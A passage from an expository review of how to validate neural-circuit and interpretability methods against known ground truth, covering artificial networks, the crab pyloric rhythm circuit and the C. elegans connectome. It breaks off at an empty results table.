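Measurements of selectivity also depend on which stimuli the researcher tries. Bae, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles*, trained a network to sort small pictures into ten classes. Each output unit stood for one class, so they knew what those units represented without knowing how the network computed it. When they showed it pictures from every class, the truck class explained 61% of the variance in the truck unit's activity. Without any truck pictures, the unit seemed to represent automobiles, which explained 30% of the variance.

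Bae and colleagues then added one logo to all the cat pictures and another to all the dog pictures, and retrained the network. Its accuracy at telling cats from dogs rose from 38% to 78%. A map of the pixels that activate each unit showed mainly the logos. A researcher who overlooked the logos might conclude from the higher accuracy that the network had learned what the animals look like.

They also showed how a decoder can exaggerate what a network represents. The original network labelled 28% of cat pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. They then trained a linear classifier on the last hidden layer to decide only between "cat" and "not cat". It labelled 82% of the cat pictures correctly, partly because the task was easier, as guessing between two options would give 50%.

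### Whether good predictions identify the right network

Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well they predict recordings from a brain, and treat the winner as the best model of that brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this practice by replacing the brain with a target network of known design. They compared six image-recognition networks, including convolutional networks, a transformer and a recurrent network, which has feedback connections. The target always had the same architecture as one of the candidates, usually with different random starting weights, so a reliable method would rank that candidate first. They sampled 3,000 units from each layer of the target, and estimated that the coverage of real brain recordings would correspond to between 1 and 200 units.

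One of the two methods, linear regression, predicts each target unit's activity from a weighted sum of the activity in a candidate's layer. The score is the median correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The right architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers in three of the networks. In one case, the recurrent network scored highest for a target that had no feedback connections. A neuroscientist who made this mistake about a brain would report feedback that doesn't exist.

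The other method was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers as wholes:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The tables $X$ and $Y$ hold the activity of the two layers, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 0 if no unit in one layer is correlated with any unit in the other, and 1 if the two sets of activity differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. CKA always ranked the right architecture first, though some wrong ones came close. The margin grew when Han and colleagues included every unit in the target.

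Candidate models of the brain are unlikely to include an exact match, so Han and colleagues also left the target's architecture out of the candidates and tested whether 12 convolutional networks or 14 transformers resembled the target more. Across three targets, there was no significant difference between the two families for 15 layers using CKA and for 10 using regression. Realistic images distinguished the architectures better than textures and noise did.

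Another of their results suggests that the rankings may have little room left to improve. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted brain recordings at least as well as it predicted a second AlexNet with different starting weights. A score above that level may be only weak evidence that the brain has a similar architecture.

In a 2019 study of recurrent networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues had already found that similarity measures respond partly to properties unrelated to a network's function, as Lindsay reports. Certain features of how the activity changed over time indicated the computation more consistently. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) deliberately produced a mismatch by training small networks to recognize handwritten digits, some with an added training term that pushed units to specialize in single digits. The two types of network had matching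 scores on what a decoder could read from them, but units in the specialized networks responded sharply to particular digits, while units in the others gave graded responses to several.

Models of a system's dynamics (the rules by which its activity changes over time) can fail in a similar way. In 2020, Genkin and Engel fitted flexible models to artificial data with known dynamics. Nautilus reports that the models that predicted best were sometimes the least like the system that generated the data.

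In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (2020), Das and Fiete simulated networks with known connections and tried to infer those connections from the activity. Even with unlimited recordings from every cell, sophisticated methods tended to report connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but not connected. This happens when the model used for inference doesn't match the network's real dynamics, which is hard to avoid in a brain. Das and Fiete suggested that recording while a suppressive signal pushes the circuit far from its usual state might reduce the errors.

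### How many explanations a small network has

All these tests assume that there is one right explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Eighty-five circuits still computed XOR perfectly after the rest of the network was removed. The units in each circuit were then read as logic gates. A reading assigns every unit a cutoff and treats activity above it as 1 and activity below it as 0. It is valid if each unit's value follows from the values in the layer before. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

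A circuit from a second XOR network shows how one unit can have two readings. Both units in its first layer are most active when neither input is 1, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are. With a low cutoff, such a unit computes "not both", and with a high cutoff it computes "neither". Either unit can have the low cutoff while the other has the high one:

| Inputs that are 1 | Account 1: unit 1 "not both", unit 2 "neither" | Account 2: unit 1 "neither", unit 2 "not both" | Next unit | Output |
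|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

In both accounts, the next unit is 0 only when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, and the output is the opposite of that unit's value. The accounts match on every output but differ in what units 1 and 2 represent. Méloux and colleagues found 24 valid interpretations of this circuit.

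Activation patching could rule out at least one of these two accounts. Suppose that both inputs are 0, and the experimenter overwrites unit 1 with its activity from a run in which one input is 1. In account 1, the unit's value is 1 in both runs, so the output should stay at 0. In account 2, the patch lowers the value from 1 to 0, so the output should change to 1.

Méloux and colleagues used interventions like this in a second type of search, which starts with an algorithm and looks for units that could carry its variables. They patched the network and the algorithm in the same way and measured how often their outputs agreed. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 ways to pair a run to copy from with a run to copy into, and a mapping is perfect if the outputs agree for all 16. In the main network, they tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.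 In the second network, they tried 56 formulas for XOR and found valid mappings for four, so the interventions ruled out most of the formulas but didn't identify a single one.

Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

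These counts need careful interpretation. Two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate, and a task with four inputs offers few chances to tell explanations apart. However, the researchers left out the largest circuits in most of their experiments, so the true numbers are higher. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why.

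Méloux and colleagues say that having several valid explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a network. But it is a problem for a benchmark that accepts only one circuit as correct, because a tool that found a different but equally valid circuit would get a low score. In their experiments, more than one explanation remained even when they preferred the simplest. They suggest accepting an explanation only if there is a justification for the parts it leaves out and it passes several kinds of test.

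*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) applies several checks to neurons that seem to signal when a language model is making something up. One check finds the share of selected neurons whose activity has a correlation above 0.7 with that of a neuron outside the set. If the share is more than about 30%, the method could easily have chosen a different set. Another check repeats the selection on resampled data and divides the number of neurons that two selections share by the number that appear in either. Two sets of ten neurons with eight in common score 8/12, or 0.67, just below the required 0.7. A method that makes the same mistake every time would still pass this check, so the researchers also scale the neurons' activity up and down to measure the effect on the model.

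## The crab's stomach rhythm circuit as a test of wiring inference

Whether one neuron has a synapse onto another has a single right answer, even though a small network can have thousands of valid interpretations. Biologists know these answers for a nine-neuron circuit that drives part of the crab's stomach. Several teams have used this circuit to test methods that infer wiring, without stimulating or damaging any cell, from the timing of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire.

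### The circuit and its rhythm

The pyloric circuit is part of the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 neurons. It rhythmically moves a filter that lets small food particles through to the hindgut and holds back larger ones for more chewing (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011, *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*).

One anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons form the circuit's pacemaker. Electrical junctions join these three cells, so they fire together, and most studies treat them as one unit, called PD here. The remaining cells are one lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and five pyloric (PY) neurons. The five PY neurons also count as one unit.

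The pacemaker produces bursts of spikes on its own. Each burst inhibits LP and PY, which fire on the rebound when the inhibition wears off, LP before PY. Then the pacemaker fires again. In lobsters, which have the same three-phase rhythm, a cycle takes about 1.5 seconds on average.

Three units allow six directed connections, and the circuit has five of them, all inhibitory. PD and LP inhibit each other, LP and PY inhibit each other, and PD inhibits PY. The connection from LP to PY is weak and the other four are strong. PY has no synapse onto PD, even though PD always fires soon after PY. A method that infers influence from firing order will therefore produce a false connection from PY to PD.

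### How biologists established the wiring

Recordings alone were not enough to determine how the neurons were connected. In the early 1980s, Judith Eisen and Eve Marder recorded from inside the AB, PD and LP neurons of a lobster. Marder (2015), in *Understanding Brains*, recalls that they realized "to our horror" that nine different circuits were consistent with their recordings.

A small inhibitory signal appeared in AB after each LP spike, and the electrical junctions made its origin ambiguous. LP might have a synapse onto AB, or it might inhibit only PD, with the signal then spreading to AB through the junctions. To decide between these explanations, Eisen and Marder killed individual cells or pairs of cells by filling them with dye and shining light on them. They found that LP doesn't inhibit AB directly.

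This evidence is largely independent of the methods tested later, because those methods use only the timing of spikes in an undisturbed circuit. However, the tests treated AB and PD as one unit, so they did not cover the hardest part of the original problem, which was distinguishing AB from PD. Eisen and Marder had to kill cells to do that. The wiring diagram also comes from lobsters, although Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011) say in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* that crabs have the same core circuit.

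### Granger causality finds the firing order

Kispersky and colleagues recorded spikes from four crabs and applied linear Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another. This method also made errors on the microprocessor. It needs smooth signals, so they replaced each spike with a bump that starts at the spike and then fades. They analysed 3 to 10 seconds per crab and fitted models that used the previous 400 milliseconds, about 40% of a cycle, to make predictions. With a whole cycle of history, each neuron's own past would predict its future so well that no other neuron could improve the prediction.

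In all four crabs, the test found a ring in which PD influences LP, LP influences PY, and PY influences PD, which is the order in which the cells fire. The first two connections are real, but the third is the only one of the six possible connections that is absent. The test also missed the other three real connections. Any three picks would include at least two real connections, so the test did as badly as three picks could.

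To find out why, the researchers simulated three neurons with the same wiring but made them fire irregularly. The test then found four of the five real connections, narrowly missed the fifth, and correctly found no influence from PY to PD. They also analysed 84 versions of a more realistic model (12 circuits at seven temperatures each). None had a synapse from PY to PD, but the average Granger score for that connection was 0.22 in circuits with a normal rhythm and 0.15 in those with an abnormal one. Kispersky and colleagues conclude that the rhythm causes the error. The pacemaker generates its own rhythm, so PD fires at a predictable interval after PY, and PY's spikes help to predict PD's without causing them.

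Srinivasan and Stevens instead blame the circuit's robustness, its ability to keep working when disturbed. They expect the problem to be worse in vertebrates, whose brains have redundant neurons. But the simulations compared regular with irregular firing, not robust with fragile circuits, so they support the rhythm explanation.

The scores were also a poor measure of synaptic strength. Across the 84 simulations, a synapse's strength explained at most 5% of the variation in its Granger score, because the score also depends on how readily the receiving neuron responds. *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate* (2026) describes a related problem in two simulated brain regions that inhibit each other. Strengthening one connection raised its score but lowered the other connection's score.

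### A model of individual spikes

In *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity*, Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the recordings, but modelled individual spikes instead of smooth rates and measured the size of each influence instead of its statistical significance.

Their point-process model divides time into short bins and gives the probability that a neuron $Y$ fires in bin $t$:

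$$P(Y \text{ fires in bin } t) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k h_k\,y_{t-k} + \sum_k f_k\,x_{t-k} + \sum_k g_k\,z_{t-k}\Big)$$

Here $y$, $x$ and $z$ are 1 in bins where neurons $Y$, $X$ and $Z$ fired and 0 otherwise, and $b$ sets the baseline. The numbers $h_k$ form a filter that describes how a spike from $Y$ changes $Y$'s own chance of firing $k$ bins later. The filters $f_k$ and $g_k$ describe how spikes from $X$ and $Z$ change $Y$'s chance of firing. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. In the main recording, the filters covered the previous 0.4 seconds of a neuron's own spikes and the previous 0.1 seconds of the other neurons' spikes. The researchers chose these lengths with a standard criterion that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters.

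The strength of the coupling from $X$ to $Y$ is the area under its filter:

$$C_{X\to Y} = \Big|\sum_k f_k\Big|$$

A filter that stays at −2 for 20 milliseconds has the same area as one that stays at −0.4 for 100 milliseconds, so a brief, strong effect counts as much as a long, weak one.

The S-shaped function $\sigma$ matters because strong inhibition makes a linear model predict negative firing rates, whereas $\sigma$ levels off at zero. When the fitted point-process model generated its own spikes, it kept up the rhythm for at least 500 seconds in nine of ten runs. The linear model's activity began to diverge after two seconds.

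Statistical significance could not distinguish the absent coupling from the real ones, because all six were highly significant. A significance test checks whether an influence differs from zero, and with enough data it detects even a tiny improvement in prediction. In a regular rhythm, every neuron's spikes carry some information about when the others will fire, so about 15 seconds of data were enough to make all six couplings significant. The estimated coupling strengths, by contrast, stabilized after about 30 seconds and did not keep growing with more data.

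Gerhard and colleagues tried all four combinations of model and measure. The table shows in how many of the four crabs the absent connection came out weakest:

| Model | Measured by Granger score | Measured by area under the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model of firing rates | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Point-process model | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

They then applied the successful combination to two more recordings, made before and after adding a drug. Picrotoxin, which blocks inhibitory synapses, reduced the five real couplings by an average of 85%. Caesium chloride blocks a current that helps neurons recover from inhibition, so the researchers expected inhibition to have more effect, and the real couplings grew by an average of 450%. The coupling for the absent connection remained the weakest throughout. Caesium chloride acted on the neurons' own currents and had no immediate effect on the synapses,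 so coupling strength is not the same as synaptic strength and, like the Granger score, partly reflects how the receiving neuron responds.

### How much the success proves

This test was easier than it sounds, though later researchers have counted the result as a success. For example, *Identifying Effective Connectivity between Stochastic Neurons with Variable-Length Memory* (2024) cites it as a successful case of inferring connections from spikes.

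The model gave all six possible connections some strength, so the researchers needed a threshold to decide which ones to include in the wiring diagram. They set it using prior knowledge of roughly how many connections to expect, or how strong they should be. A threshold set to keep four connections would have removed the weak but real one from LP to PY, and one set to keep six would have included the false one.

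A random ranking would put the absent connection last one time in six. Four independent random rankings would all do so one time in 1,296, but the four crabs are not independent tests because they have the same wiring and firing order. A method that happened to rank the absent connection last in one crab would probably do so in all of them. The repeated result shows that the method is consistent, but doesn't show that it would work on a circuit with different wiring.

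Even one in six makes the task look harder than it was, because the model measured only three of the couplings. After a PD spike, for instance, PY never fires within the next tenth of a second, because LP's turn comes first. The best-fitting filter is then infinitely negative, so Gerhard and colleagues capped it at an arbitrary value. The same happened for all three connections that run against the firing order:

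| Connection | Real strength | Kispersky and colleagues | Gerhard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD to LP | strong | found | third weakest |
| LP to PY | weak | found | second weakest |
| PY to PD | absent | found | weakest |
| PD to PY | strong | missed | capped |
| LP to PD | strong | missed | capped |
| PY to LP | strong | missed | capped |

The capped connections automatically came out strong, so the absent one only had to come out weaker than the other two, which would happen by chance one time in three. The model also ranked those two correctly, but all three would land in the right order by chance one time in six, so this is still weak evidence.

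Finally, before the researchers chose the new model and measure, they knew the right answer and that the earlier method had failed. They did use a fixed criterion to set the filter lengths, there are good reasons to model spikes as discrete events, and the two drug experiments used new recordings. But a convincing test would fix the whole procedure in advance and apply it to a circuit in which a different connection is missing.

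### Transfer entropy on a simulated circuit

Shorten, Spinney and Lizier (2021), in *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains*, avoided the need for a threshold based on the expected wiring. Transfer entropy measures how much a source neuron $Y$ reveals about what a target neuron $X$ does next, beyond what the pasts of $X$ and any other recorded neuron $Z$ already reveal:

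$$T_{Y\to X\mid Z} = I\big(X_t\,;\,Y_{<t}\,\big|\,X_{<t},\,Z_{<t}\big)$$

The right-hand side is how much learning the past of $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$ at time $t$, when the pasts of $X$ and $Z$ are already known. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, this is equivalent to Granger causality, but transfer entropy doesn't assume that the system is linear.

The usual way to estimate transfer entropy is to divide time into bins. Wide bins blur the timing of spikes, while narrow ones create more possible histories than a recording can cover. Shorten and colleagues instead described each neuron's history by the intervals between its latest spikes. They compared the histories that preceded the target neuron's spikes with those at random moments.

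To judge significance, they compared the result with results from artificial data in which the source has no influence of its own on the target. An older procedure makes such data by shifting the source's spikes in time, but this also destroys the source's relationship with the third neuron. The new procedure preserves that relationship, so the artificial data still contain correlations that the third neuron explains.

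The researchers tested both methods on nine simulations of a circuit modelled on the pyloric one, with 20,000 spikes from each target neuron. The new method made two mistakes in 54 decisions (six possible connections in each of nine runs), both missed connections. The older method wrongly reported an influence from PY to PD in every run, even when the researchers replaced the time shift with a better procedure. They therefore attribute much of the failure to the bins.

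This is a stronger result than the ranking of six couplings, because the method correctly classified nearly every connection without being given the number of connections. It also detected LP's influence on PD, which is hard to see because the pacemaker keeps bursting without LP, and LP changes the timing only slightly. But the simulation was a favourable case, since the three recorded neurons were the entire circuit. In most brain recordings, unrecorded neurons can influence both source and target. The simulations also provided more data than the crab recordings. Even a neuron firing continuously at the 20-millisecond intervals typical of LP's bursts would produce only 15,000 spikes in 300 seconds, the length of the longest of the four original recordings. Shorten and colleagues report similar results with other numbers of spikes, but they didn't test the method on the crab recordings.

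### Many circuits with the same rhythm

A wiring diagram doesn't include the strengths of the synapses or the electrical properties of the neurons. To find out how precisely a circuit must set these, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the pyloric circuit with every combination from a list of possible values. Their model had seven synapses, because PD's connections to LP and PY each consist of a fast synapse from AB and a slow one from the PD cells. The three synapses onto PY had six possible strengths and the other four had five, including zero in each case. With five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, this made

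$$6^3 \times 5^4 \times 5 \times 5 \times 6 = 20{,}250{,}000 \text{ circuits.}$$

Of these, 4,047,375 (20%) produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then required 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, to lie within two standard deviations of the average recorded from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the original set), which included all 150 combinations of model neurons.

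Biologists use the term degeneracy when different mechanisms or settings produce the same behaviour. Two of the circuits had almost identical rhythms, although every synaptic strength and membrane property that the researchers compared differed at least threefold. Among circuits that matched a chosen one to within 10% on all 15 features, the strengths of most synapses still varied over the whole range. But some settings did matter. The synapse from LP to PY was almost always weak, as it is in real animals, and the speed of the rhythm depended mainly on the pacemaker. Nearly 98% of the combinations failed the strict test, so the values can't be chosen arbitrarily, even though many combinations work.

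More recent models give similar results. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their permitted ranges, even though all the circuits had closely matched timing.

Simulations can show that a circuit is possible without showing that any animal has it. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues dispute the conclusion that real circuits have widely varying parameters, and discuss whether a database of models can answer such a question. But Prinz and colleagues cite direct evidence of variation. In measurements of the same neuron in different animals, the strength of a given membrane current varied severalfold.

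Degeneracy also exposes a weakness in the point-process result. Some of the simulated circuits that passed the strict test had no synapse from LP to PD. In the average lobster, LP stops firing about 0.3 seconds before PD starts, while the filters in the main crab recording covered only 0.1 seconds. If the point-process model were applied to such a circuit, it would therefore assign the maximum inhibition to a connection that doesn't exist. The model's rhythm survived when Gerhard and colleagues deleted the connection from PY to PD, but degeneracy makes this weak evidence about the wiring, because the rhythm can also survive the loss of a real connection. Inferring the wiring requires either using small variations in timing, as Shorten and colleagues did, or disturbing the circuit.

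Disturbing the circuit doesn't always identify a single mechanism either. Marder describes a five-neuron model in which three entirely different mechanisms produce almost identical changes in the rhythm. But some disturbances can distinguish circuits that otherwise look the same. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) gives the example of injecting current into a rhythmic network, which causes shifts in the timing of its cells that reveal the strengths of individual connections.

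A benchmark that compares a fitted model's parameters with one "correct" set would therefore reject many models that reproduce the rhythm equally well. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) describes a method that instead estimates a probability distribution over all 31 parameters of a pyloric model, which shows which combinations are consistent with the data. Researchers could score such a method on whether the distribution includes the values measured in the animal and whether the models it rates as most probable correctly predict the effects of new disturbances.

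## The roundworm's complete wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons and was the first animal to have its complete connectome mapped. Biologists published the map in 1986 and have been correcting it ever since. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), Varshney, Chen and colleagues called the published versions neither accurate nor complete and assembled a better one from old and new electron micrographs. The wiring varies little between worms, so researchers can combine results from many animals.

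The worm has a complete wiring diagram and many more neurons than the crab's rhythm circuit, but it is a less obvious benchmark than this suggests, because a connectome leaves out much of what determines one neuron's effect on another. It doesn't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strong or fast it is, and it omits chemical signals that travel between cells without a synapse. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY, but it excites AIY by releasing a different chemical. Biologists know the worm's wiring much better than its computations, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still describes the relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

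### How the worm withdraws from touch

One of the worm's best-understood behaviours is its escape from a gentle touch. It moves backwards when touched near the head and forwards when touched near the tail. In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985) first traced the synapses in electron micrographs of thin slices. The circuit has six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (which relay signals between other neurons) and 69 motor neurons (which drive the muscles). The researchers then used a laser to kill the precursors of selected cells and observed how the worms behaved without those cells.

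Three of the receptors (the two ALM cells and AVM) trigger the backward escape, and the two PLM cells trigger the forward one. The sixth, PVM, also responds to gentle touch, but *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* reports that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an escape. PVM would be a useful test case in a benchmark, because a tool that selects neurons by their responses would wrongly include it in the escape circuit.

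Laser ablation also revealed backup pathways. Towlson and Barabási (2020) recount in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* that worms could no longer move backwards when they lacked both the AVA and AVD interneurons, but still could when they lacked only one type.

Because these results came from ablation, using them to validate an ablation tool would be partly circular. For some cells, there is also evidence from other methods. *Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation* reports that the PVC interneurons have been confirmed as essential for the response to touch near the tail by experiments that control neurons with light and by recordings of calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. The circuit can therefore serve as ground truth for which cells are needed for the escape, but it is less useful for checking claims about what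 the interneurons represent.

### Predicting from the wiring which neurons movement needs

Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017), in *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, tried to predict the results of ablations from the wiring alone. The connectome is so dense that removing any one class of neurons still leaves a path from the touch receptors to every muscle. They therefore asked how many muscles the receptors could control independently, using a linear approximation of the worm's dynamics:

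$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx$$

Here $x$ is the activity of 279 neurons and 95 muscles, measured relative to a resting state, and $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change. The table $A$ holds the connections, $B$ specifies which receptors get the touch signals $u$, and $C$ selects the muscles, whose activity is $y$.

Suppose one neuron drives two muscles, and its connection to the second is twice as strong as its connection to the first. The second muscle's activity then always changes twice as fast as the first's, so the neuron can't move one muscle without the other. Controlling the two muscles independently requires at least two independent signals.

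In the intact network, the receptors could independently control 89 of the 95 muscles. Yan and colleagues removed each of the 103 neuron classes in turn and found nine whose loss lowered that number: the seven main classes of motor neuron, the AVA interneurons and a motor neuron called PDB. Repeating the analysis with motor neurons as the targets instead of muscles added AVB, AVD and PVC. Earlier experiments had implicated 11 of these 12 classes in movement, so PDB was the only new prediction. It is one of five motor neurons that carry independent signals to a group of seven muscles. Without it, signals still reach all seven, but the worm can control only four of them independently instead of five.

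The researchers then killed PDB in 43 worms and compared them with 35 that had undergone a mock operation. Worms normally make their deepest turns towards the belly. The control worms made 81.9% of these turns in that direction, compared with 63.8% for the worms without PDB.

The analysis also predicted that, among the six DD motor neurons, losing DD04, DD05 or DD06 would reduce control of the muscles, while losing DD01, DD02 or DD03 would not. Yan and colleagues tested four of the six. Killing DD04 or DD05 reduced tail movement, and killing DD02 or DD03 had no significant effect.

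These experiments are better evidence than the 11 classes that biologists already knew about, but simpler rules could have made the same predictions. PDB connects directly to muscles, so anyone who assumed that motor neurons matter for movement would have picked it too. That rule can't separate the DD cells from one another, but their position might, because they are numbered from head to tail and the affected movement was in the tail. The analysis predicted only that worms without PDB would lose some control, not that they would turn the wrong way. It also modelled responses to touch, whereas the experiments measured spontaneous crawling. Yan and colleagues report no new ablations in the 91 classes that the analysis found dispensable, so their experiments can't show how many important neurons it missed.

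Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, reject the method itself. They calculated how often each cell appears in the smallest sets of cells needed to control the whole network. The scores were nearly uniform, and muscles averaged almost twice the score of motor neurons, which makes no biological sense because signals flow from neurons to muscles. But Yan and colleagues made a different calculation, fixing the inputs at the touch receptors and measuring the effect of removing cells, so the strange ranking doesn't refute their predictions.

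Jiang and Lai's other objection, that neurons are highly nonlinear, is more serious. Yan and colleagues had justified the linear approximation in their original paper by arguing that if it is controllable, so is the real system. This supports predictions that a neuron is dispensable, but not predictions that a neuron is necessary, because a nonlinear system can remain controllable when its linear approximation is not. For example, a parked car can't move sideways in the linear approximation, but a driver can get it into a parking space by steering while going forwards and backwards. The case that PDB, DD04 and DD05 are necessary therefore depends on the ablations, not on the theory.

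Towlson and Barabási later applied the method to all 38,781 pairs of neurons. They predicted that 57 of these pairs were ones where control of the muscles would fall only if both neurons were missing, but they didn't test these predictions in worms.

### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how neurons affect each other. They genetically modified worms so that a focused laser could activate a single neuron while a microscope recorded calcium in the others. In each of 113 worms, they stimulated a new neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes.

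The measurements covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them (6%), stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, which the researchers called a functional connection. They used a separate test to identify pairs that reliably had no connection. Many pairs passed neither test and remain undecided.

The wiring only loosely predicted which neurons were functionally connected. Pairs with a direct synapse were the most likely to be functionally connected, and the likelihood fell as the shortest path between two neurons grew longer. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs reliably showed no functional connection.

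A signal can also take indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They based connection strengths on the connectome and used gene expression to infer whether each connection excites or inhibits. Neuron pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the $R^2$ was below zero, so the predictions were worse overall than assigning the average response to every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements without adding connections improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

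Signals outside synapses explain part of the gap. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which diffuse to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms with a defect in this release. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their signals matched the wiring somewhat better, though still poorly. The neuron RID, for example, has only a few, weak outgoing synapses. Stimulating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not respond. These responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

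The researchers found 53 pairs with a functional connection in normal worms and reliably none in the mutants. This is far fewer than 1,310 but probably an underestimate, because a pair that also communicates through synapses would keep its connection in the mutants. The map may also not describe a healthy, moving animal. The worms were immobilized, and the modified strain crawled at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second when free, compared with 0.15 for normal worms.

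### Models that combine wiring and activity

The wiring turned out to be informative despite the poor agreement. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024), Creamer, Leifer and Pillow built a connectome-constrained model, in which one neuron can directly influence another only where the worm has a synapse between them. They fitted the strengths of these influences to part of the 2023 recordings, then stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the responses with those of worms they had not used for fitting.

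The model's predictions correlated with the measured responses 92% as strongly as the responses of one group of worms correlated with those of another. This doesn't mean the model explained 92% of the variation, because if the two groups' responses had a correlation of only 0.50, a model with a correlation of 0.46 would reach 92%. The model could also predict a held-out neuron's activity from the activity of the others. Models with the same number of connections but shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that are not in the connectome didn't improve the predictions.

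One possible reason for the improvement is that synapse counts predict connection strength poorly. This can't be the whole explanation, because Randi and colleagues also fitted the strengths and still got poor agreement, though they used simplifying assumptions.

Leifer, who led both studies, concludes that "most signaling is happening along the wires", according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. Creamer adds that signals outside synapses may still be very important for individual pairs of neurons. The model can't settle this, because it might reproduce the effect of a neuropeptide signal with a chain of synapses. Testing it on held-out worms of the same strain wouldn't reveal the error, since they would have the same neuropeptide signal. Recordings from the mutants could, because the synapses would remain but the response would be gone. In the same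 article, the neuroscientist Hannes Buelow suggests testing a part of the connectome whose pathways are relatively well understood, such as the sensory system.

Other models rely on the wiring in similar ways. In 2022, Mi, Xu and colleagues had already found in *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity* that the wiring helps predict the activity of withheld neurons. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates a core group of neurons involved in movement and reproduces their seemingly random switching between forward and backward crawling. However, over a hundred other neurons drive this group, and the published version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, takes their activity from recordings instead of simulating it. Some of the model's realism may therefore come from the recordings.

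### Which map to score a tool against

The right map for scoring a tool depends on what the tool is meant to find. Suppose neuron A has a synapse onto B, B has one onto C, and stimulating A activates both. The signal map then contains a connection from A to C that is absent from the wiring diagram. A tool that infers synapses, like those tested on the crab's spikes, should be scored against the wiring diagram, while one that estimates how changing one component affects another should be scored against the signal map. Activation patching is of the second kind, because its effects also spread along every route from the patched component to the output.

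The choice also affects broad claims about organization. The Transmitter reports that in most of the brain, groups of neurons that are closely wired together don't match the groups that respond together. The neurons with the most synaptic partners are also mostly different from those with the most functional connections.

Neither map shows what a neuron represents. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023) provides an atlas of how the worm's neuron types encode its behaviour. But the atlas comes from models fitted to recordings, so it is not independent ground truth for a feature-discovery method that also uses recordings.

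The materials for a benchmark are already available, since *Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data* (2024) has put many recordings and connectomes into a common public format. Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, scored several methods against both maps. Their own method learns which changes in brain activity are likely from one moment to the next, and uses this to estimate how each neuron influences the others. They chose its settings without looking at either map, then applied it to four-minute recordings from 21 worms. These are the AUROC scores, for which chance is 0.5:

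| Method | Wiring diagram | Signal map |
|---|---|---|
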